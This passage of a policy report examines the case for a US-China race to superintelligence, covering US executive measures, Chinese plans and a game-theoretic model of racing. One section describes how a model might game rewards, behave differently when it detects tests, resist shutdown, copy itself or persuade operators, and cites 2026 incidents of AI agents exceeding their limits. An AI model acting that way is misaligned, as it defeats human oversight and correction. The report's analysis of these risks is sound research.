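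A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, went much further. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which this report calls superintelligence. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for their supplies. DX is the Pentagon's highest priority rating and obliges manufacturers to fill the rated orders before others.

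Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a thin argument for premise 3. Jeffrey Ding's history of the chemical industry, in which Germany led but the United States gained more, suggests that being first often does not determine which country gains most. The commission largely took premises 1 and 5 for granted, and its recommendation did not address how to control the machine. Congress did not create the programme in the defence act it passed a year later.

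President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race to build the largest AI ecosystem, rather than to be first to build AI beyond the smartest humans. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," the White House wrote, and would gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means chips, models, developers and customers. A country can increase its share of these every year without the race ending, and a country that falls behind can recover. The plan therefore does not depend on the strong form of any of the six premises. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership. The plan also recommended research on interpreting and controlling frontier models,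 because even their developers understand them poorly.

Several executive orders use similar language for different purposes. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He compared the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, but its task is to train scientific models on federal data, which is ordinary AI. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) promises "dominance across many domains", and its practical purpose is to challenge state AI laws. An order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) refers to "global AI dominance" and gives a government committee 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems.

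Congress dealt with AGI more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, what adversaries are doing, and how the armed forces could adopt such systems while people keep the ability to override them. The case for the committee requires only that AGI is possible. A member of Congress could vote for it while thinking that AGI would probably take 50 years, because studying the question takes few resources.

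The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, with projects on drone swarms, battle-management agents and combat simulation. He also told the department to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. This is all ordinary military AI, and trials could justify it. But Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the extent to which a system does what its makers intend. That judgement may be sensible for a program that drafts supply orders and makes an occasional mistake, but applying it to a superintelligence would mean dismissing premise 6. Hegseth set no limit on how capable a system could be for the judgement to still apply.

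### The measures of autumn 2026

Executive Order 14434 gave all AI the official name "Super Intelligence", which removed much of the remaining difference between the two cases. The order creates no programme and provides no money, and the only cost it assigns in the text that Hindustan Times reprinted is the cost of publishing it.

Official language changed quickly. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, now has a Data and Super Intelligence Strategy. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* says it covers data standards, the reuse of software tools and staff training. The command's "data and super intelligence officer" said that SI was "applicable to anyone and everyone". The implementation plan is dated 1 September, four weeks before Trump's order, so the new name presumably did not affect its contents. The former AI Safety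 Institute has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes.

On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls to ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. These promises concern premise 6 and would be useful whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

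The promises are also weak. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration prefers, for now, to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

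The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same day.

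Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The Force's report on risks, opportunities and the government's role is due after 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

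The Force coordinates and makes recommendations. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force's charter directs it to review the government's arrangements for reporting breaches and hacks, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" at its first meeting, on 15 October. The last topic could include control of a superintelligence, but it could equally mean liability for a customer-service program's mistakes.

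The Justice Department has since formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Its founding memorandum, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, mentions misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Here too, "super intelligence" is a new name for ordinary AI. The only part that resembles premise 4 is the demand that American leadership "be safeguarded against compromise".

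| Measure | What it rests on | New money | Authority | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | ordinary and frontier AI | none | directs national security agencies | 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models |
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | superintelligence, under the name AGI | asked Congress for multiyear funds | advisory | none |
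| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | ordinary AI, in the language of a race | none | guides agencies | none for the plan as a whole |
| AGI steering committee, fiscal 2026 act | AGI as a possibility | none specified | studies and advises | report by 31 January 2027 |
| AI Acceleration Strategy, January 2026 | ordinary military AI | no total stated | directs the Department of War | newest models in use 30 days after release |
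| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | blurs the two | none | governs official wording | draft definition by 28 November 2026 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | frontier models, under the name "Super Intelligence" | none | voluntary | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | blurs the two | none announced | coordinates and recommends | report about 1 February 2027 |

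None of these measures funds a project to build a superintelligence, although a secret programme could exist. The public record shows that the government talks about an all-or-nothing race but mostly buys, tests and protects ordinary AI, while private companies do the building.

### What Clayton, Bessent and Trump assume

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* in October. He said that being second would increase "the identified, and unidentified, risks" from adversaries, while being first would help the country to deal with them. He did not say what the United States should be first to do. If "super intelligence" means all AI, as the order provides, a country can be ahead or behind but cannot be the first to reach it. Being first makes more sense as a goal if he meant a machine that nobody has yet built. But when he described the dangers on CNBC two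 weeks later, he spoke of water, electricity and defence networks, and said that AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*.

Clayton assumes premise 3, that the first state gains enough power to manage the risks, and premise 6, that the winner's own system won't be one of those risks. He offers some support for premise 5 by naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with "significant technical capability". That capability shows they could do harm with AI, but showing that any of them is pursuing superintelligence would require evidence of what they are building.

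His examples also fit poorly with his conclusion. A few weeks earlier, Frudd reports, Anthropic had found that Iran used its models to track and target US Navy ships. Iran benefited from the American lead because it was using an American company's tool. Tighter control over who can use a model would help prevent this, and a faster model might make it worse. After prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room, Clayton said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" mattered. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* points out that he did not claim a foreign state was behind it. If secrets can leave a leading laboratory so easily, the case counts against premise 4.

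Clayton does not deny the risks. In an interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause but compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and its safety together (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The comparison is reasonable for ordinary AI. But an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft until its maker fixes it, and neither the accord nor the Force gives anyone that power over a model.

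Bessent went further in September, warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. If defeat were total, almost any step that improved the odds of winning would be worth taking. The same reasoning applies to a loss of control, which could also be total, but Bessent accounts only for defeat. He assumes premises 2, 3 and 5.

The administration's chip policy doesn't match Bessent's view of the stakes. The Commerce Department has approved sales of advanced AI chips to China, and congressional Democrats have opened an investigation into the approvals, according to WilmerHale. A government that expected to lose everything if China built superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it. The sales make more sense in the race the Action Plan describes, which is to keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. Officials seem to cite superintelligence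 when they reject a pause and this dependence when they approve exports.

Trump argues mainly from premise 5. India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead* reports that he said slowing down could give China the advantage and called critics "negative forces". His argument assumes that China would not slow down too. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Without some agreement between them, neither country could easily tell whether the other had slowed down, so avoiding such structures makes it less likely that China would.

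Trump also often says that the technology is bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first and became the strongest power in the world, which supports part of premise 3. But Germany and the United States caught up within a few generations, and Britain never achieved complete domination.

### Military writers

Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer who has worked at US Space Command, takes superintelligence more seriously than most officials do. In "The Singleton Paradox", a 2023 article in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, he borrowed Bostrom's term "singleton" for an AI that makes the central decisions for a whole organisation or society. Such a machine might end war, or it might start a catastrophic one between those who had a singleton and those still trying to build one.

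Zweibelson assumes premise 1 and a strong version of premise 3, because his paradox depends on a machine powerful enough to change war itself. He doesn't assume that victory would be safe. A general who accepted his argument would have reason to fear his own singleton as well as a rival's, since it would make most of the central decisions in his place. The Marine Corps University article on the race to AGI is firmer about the need to win, but it doesn't assume that victory would be safe either.

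The military writers' case is more complete than the politicians' because they consider what the machine might do to its owner. It is also harder to act on, because they can't give planners a date, a design or a test that would show whether the danger was close. A headquarters that agreed with them would therefore probably still spend next year's budget on drones and software.

### What companies ask for

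Company leaders often cite China when they lobby Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have free access to data and American ones do not. In October 2025 the company asked the government to help build 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States only 51.

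The same argument can support either restricting chip sales to China or allowing them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that strict controls on chip exports could decide whether the United States and its allies gained a lasting lead. Unlike most people who use the argument, he gave a reason for premise 4. He said AI systems would help build better ones, which could let a temporary lead grow. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that American technology leads when the world's developers, including China's, build on it, which is a reason to let Nvidia sell them chips. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race.

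The two men can't both be right about chips, and each favours a policy that suits his company. Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells in China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use those chips. Even if all six premises were true, they would not show which policy wins the race. A company that wants a copyright exemption has to show that the exemption would make a real difference to the outcome, and citing competition with China is not enough.

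### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics think these interests explain much of the argument's popularity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the industry had first used the "AI arms race" to resist regulation and was now using it to get state support. Helberg advised the head of Palantir, a defence software company, while he sat on the commission that proposed multiyear contracts for AI firms. A council led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is responsible for the risk study for the Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* says that technology executives have deferred to Trump to protect their businesses and still need him for government contracts.

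Government bodies can benefit too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than other agencies did. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States had feared. Today a race gives security agencies grounds to claim a say in decisions that others used to make. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton, an intelligence chief, now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

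None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Armed forces that warned of German rearmament in the 1930s also wanted larger budgets, and their warnings were correct. Commercial motives also do not easily explain why, according to Frudd, some industry leaders suggested slowing development and adding oversight after AI agents broke into outside systems this year. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to suggest this, unless it expected the new rules to hurt its competitors more.

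Defenders of current policy argue that a government can't wait until a danger is certain, and that a small chance of a decisive Chinese lead justifies a large effort. Clayton similarly described AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and said that "you better get your arms around it", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

Uncertainty about superintelligence is a strong argument for preparation. Even a 10% chance of it arriving within ten years would easily justify the steering committee, better protection for model parameters and more intelligence work on what China is building. These measures would also be useful if it came late or never came. Uncertainty is a much weaker reason to speed up development because, unlike preparation, that might make both a rival's response and a loss of control more likely. An official who appeals to uncertainty has to apply it to all six premises,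 including the one about control.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with 256 seats in the House of Representatives and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count. From January they will control the committees, including their hearings and subpoenas. According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, they will also have leverage in spending negotiations and the power to block presidential nominees.

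Hearings may be the most important of these powers for the race argument, because officials who have only had to assert the argument will have to defend it under questioning. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how the Department of War uses AI in military planning, what limits apply, and how its ties to AI companies affect what it buys. Lawmakers will probably also ask whether industry pressure influenced the approval of chip sales to China. The steering committee's report and the Super Intelligence Force's report are due within about a day of each other, less than a month after the new Congress begins.

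National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. Her proposal would require much of what the White House Accord leaves to the companies.

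Observers disagree about how much will become law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. An analyst in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) instead expects two years of confrontation and gridlock, and Trump reminded Congress of his veto the day after the vote. The vote counts support the second view for any bill he opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, five more than the Democrats have, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. The National Law Review gives bipartisan measures such as chip export controls better odds. Members who believe in the race and members who fear it can both readily vote for those controls.

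Local votes may affect the pace of American AI sooner than anything Congress does. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Premise 4 assumes that a state can be the first to reach AI beyond the smartest humans if it tries. In the United States, that also depends on whether people will accept data centres and power lines in their own counties.

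## Whether China and other states are racing for superintelligence

Premise 5 of the military argument is that a rival will build a superintelligence if one's own state does not. For American defenders of the argument, that rival is nearly always China, which certainly competes in AI. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers made seven of the 28 most capable language models in March 2026, second only to American developers.

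A race here means a contest in which states give up caution for speed because each wants to be first. A government can want a large AI industry, and AI for its armed forces, without racing to build superintelligence. Many writers treat evidence of those two aims as proof of such a race.

### What Beijing's plans say about general AI

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, which set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan clearly shows an intent to compete in AI, but it came out five years before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about what Chinese leaders think of superintelligence now.

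China's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. It aims to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It never refers to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would more naturally set targets for computing power or what the best model can do.

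China's newest five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 references to AI in the plan. The newsletter describes the AGI wording as cautious because it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that rivals the human mind. The plan calls for specialised industrial models alongside general ones.

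Press reports made China's *15th Five-Year Plan* sound more dramatic than its text does. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. The passage on "unconventional measures" in an English translation of the plan lists chips, machine tools, basic software and several other industries. AI appears in the next section, which promises stronger "strategic technology deployment" in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and energy. The plan's list of research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but it is the last item under brain science, after treatments for brain diseases.

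The plans are strong evidence that China wants to lead in AI and make its own chips. They contain one short clause about AGI and, as far as these accounts show, nothing about reaching it before the United States.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, expects AI to change how wars are fought and calls the result "intelligentised" warfare. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan prioritises this transition and emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information.

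Some Chinese officers have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to keep up. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, described their idea in a 2017 report. Reaching that point doesn't require a machine smarter than the smartest humans. Automatic guns on warships already shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could decide to fire.

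These writings show that the PLA, like the Pentagon, wants to use AI in war. A Chinese plan for better drones is not evidence for premise 5, but a plan to build a machine that could disarm the United States would be.

### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The best evidence for premise 5 comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to superintelligence that treated AGI as a step toward that goal. In the roadmap's three stages, AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them.

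Opponents of an American pause soon cited Wu. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to his roadmap and to investments of over $53 billion. Wu made his announcement about a month before a public call for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper places it shortly after the call, which would make it look like an act of defiance. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it stands to gain from predicting that the world will need enormous amounts of it.

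DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, also says that its goal is AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that such companies are not typical, and that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. American Affairs describes a school of thought that expects AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world.

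Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. American companies together are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Zhipu, another Chinese developer that says it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

"Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's chief said in a remark reprinted by IT Brief New Zealand. He blamed bans on shipments of advanced chips. Beijing has made the chip shortage worse by pressing laboratories to use Chinese hardware, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes in its *China Bulletin* (2026). Beijing would be unlikely to push its best laboratories towards worse chips if it expected the contest to end within two years, but the policy makes sense if it expects to compete for decades and fears being cut off from foreign chips.

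### How the race story spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, argues that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China was a fiction at first and largely still is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He says the strong version of the story comes almost exclusively from people in the West, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

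He and three colleagues have traced who spread the story, and one of them summarises the work in *Transformer*. China's 2017 plan alarmed American officials and defence companies. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead.

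Government officials also came to believe in the race for their own reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI turned into concern that China would reach AGI first. By October 2022, this shift had helped produce sweeping American controls on chip exports. After ChatGPT appeared, some of President Biden's advisers came to think that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate.

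Talk of a race continued after this belief faded. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks described victory as a world that runs on American technology. Two administrations therefore used the word "race" for contests with different goals.

This history weakens the case for premise 5 because it shows that people were claiming there was a race long before they had good evidence of one. Altman made his claim when OpenAI was two years old and had no language model that anyone would recognise today. But a claim that began as a sales pitch can later become true, so we can't tell from this history what China is doing now. The Transformer article also acknowledges that some believers have legitimate concerns, and that the magazine's main funder paid for think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

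If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the companies, the US government has more influence over the race than premise 5 implies, because it can pass laws that bind OpenAI and Anthropic, though not Alibaba.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least in public. One of their reasons is that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Leading Chinese laboratories, by contrast, publish models for anyone to download. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang praised these models and promised to support the programmers who build on them.

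### The case that China will race

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reaches the opposite conclusion in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025). It argues that Beijing wants both wide adoption of AI and control of its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sees each as helping the other. State bodies, leading laboratories and companies work together towards these goals. The article cites the AI Plus programme as evidence that AGI is now written into China's modernisation plans.

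This conflicts with Transformer's statement that the programme never mentions AGI. Transformer is probably right about the wording, because the newsletter on the five-year plan and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) both treat the March 2026 clause as the first real mention of AGI in a major national policy document. The foundation's case therefore depends on reading support for frontier models as support for AGI. But the foundation was right about the direction of policy, because AGI entered the national plan five months after the article appeared.

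Public documents can also mislead. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but in January 1955 he and other Chinese leaders secretly decided to build one, and China tested it in 1964. An AI project would be harder to hide in one respect, because it would need a very large number of chips, which China can't easily buy or make. But a government could take over the data centres its companies have already built.

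Beijing has considerable power over those companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that it told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, and that the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment. If officials can tell laboratories which chips to use, they could probably also order them to pool those chips, but Transformer notes that they have made no concerted move to do so. American companies are trying to build superintelligence without Washington pooling their chips, so a Chinese effort might not need a central project either.

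The strongest argument for concern is that China doesn't have to race yet. A country a few months behind can see which methods work, avoid the leader's failed experiments and learn from the leader's models. It can commit the state's resources once superintelligence looks achievable. China also has more electricity, and an early surge in its chip production could put it ahead.

This is a good reason for an American official to worry about being overtaken, but it is a poor defence of premise 5 because it depends on the United States building a superintelligence first. If the United States did not, China would have to find the method and pay for the failures itself, and its plans contain little sign that it intends to. The evidence that China would build a superintelligence after the United States did is much stronger than the evidence that it would build one even if the United States did not.

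CNAS takes a position between the two camps. It finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet, and may never be, the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. It would suggest that this had changed if Beijing pooled its companies' chips or set targets for capability instead of adoption. So would Chinese laboratories ceasing to release their best models, or their leading researchers ceasing to publish, as the nuclear physicists did.

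### The missile gap

If a state wrongly believes that others are racing for superintelligence, its reaction can help start a race. Political scientists call this mechanism the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond, and the first state then sees their response as proof that it was right to be afraid.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, is a well-documented example. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies could not count the missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build if it tried. In late 1957 they thought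 it might have 500 within about five years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In September 1961 satellite photographs led American intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number may have been as low as four. The missile gap was in America's favour. By then Kennedy had sped up production of missiles and missile submarines, and the United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 land-based long-range missiles.

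Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. His successors built many more long-range missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500, more than the United States. The gap that Americans had feared in 1960 had become real, although Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles and might have done so anyway.

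The main American mistake in 1957 was to treat the Soviet Union's capabilities as a forecast of its actions. People make the same mistake when they cite the skill of Chinese laboratories as evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. The mistake was easier to excuse in 1957 because Khrushchev was claiming to be ahead, whereas Caixin Global calls the tone of Beijing's new AI plan "remarkably subdued".

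The comparison is less reassuring in other ways. Americans overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, but they were right that it was building them. Satellites could correct that estimate by photographing launch sites. They can photograph data centres too, but the images don't show what the computers inside are training.

Some steps in a similar spiral have already happened. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, and China has put chips on its list for unconventional measures. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

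American statements matter as well as American controls. In July 2025, while experts were meeting in Shanghai, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. The CNAS report advises Washington to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These preparations may be prudent, but a Chinese official who read the advice could reasonably conclude that China needed to move faster.

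China's nuclear history suggests that this is a real danger. Mao and his colleagues decided to build the bomb as a new crisis developed over Taiwan, after American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons during the Korean War.

### Russia and the Gulf states

A leader's words may reveal little about a country's prospects. In September 2017, for example, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Americans often quote this as a sign of a global race, but less often add that he called a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge.

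Russia has few of the resources needed to lead in AI. Sanctions since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have cut it off from most legal sources of advanced chips, and many of its programmers have left. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024 ranked it 31st of 83 countries. Putin has since sought AI partnerships with China and other friendly states. Russia can't plausibly reach superintelligence first, but it can try to make sure its nuclear weapons would survive an attack by whoever does.

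The Middle East Institute reports that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both wealthy, are building their own AI industries and that each wants the upper hand in the region. Neither needs to beat the United States or China to achieve that. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to host a five-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, which American companies will help build and will use.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes two ideas of victory, one economic and one military. If the contest is economic, like a race to secure oil, both superpowers have reason to court neutral countries as customers and hosts. If it is military, the superpowers have reason to keep their best systems away from countries that might leak them. The Emirates have bet mainly on an economic contest, but the chips for Abu Dhabi need American export licences, so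 Washington can cut off the supply if it comes to see the contest as military.

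## Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Premise 6 of the military argument is that a state could control the superintelligence it builds. The argument concludes that the state should build it as fast as it can. But a state that hurries has less time to make the machine safe, and its hurry affects what rivals decide to do. A government could therefore expect superintelligence to bring decisive power and still be better off not racing for it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this would be true.

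### How a machine could escape control

Developers train a model partly by rewarding what it does, but they can't see directly why it does it. If they reward models for producing software reports that show no faults, one model may learn to fix the faults and another to leave them out of the report, and both would score equally well. As Rendall and colleagues explain, many goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a model may act quite differently in use. Frontier models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

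A wrong goal that is only a nuisance in a weak model could be a disaster in a superintelligence. More resources help with almost any goal, and a machine can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off, so a superintelligence could have reason to gain resources and resist correction even if it weren't conscious and didn't hate people. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it running.

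On several occasions in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of these incidents as evidence that models knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incidents show that developers can't yet reliably keep agents within limits. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, since people could still switch these agents off.

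Researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government therefore has to decide how much risk it would accept and how much risk racing would add.

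### Why competitors cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

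They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The price is that its own AI fails slightly more often, which matters only in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and price balance when

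s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With more rivals, each team suffers from its own carelessness less often, so it cuts safety further. With more enmity, winning is worth more. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
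|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
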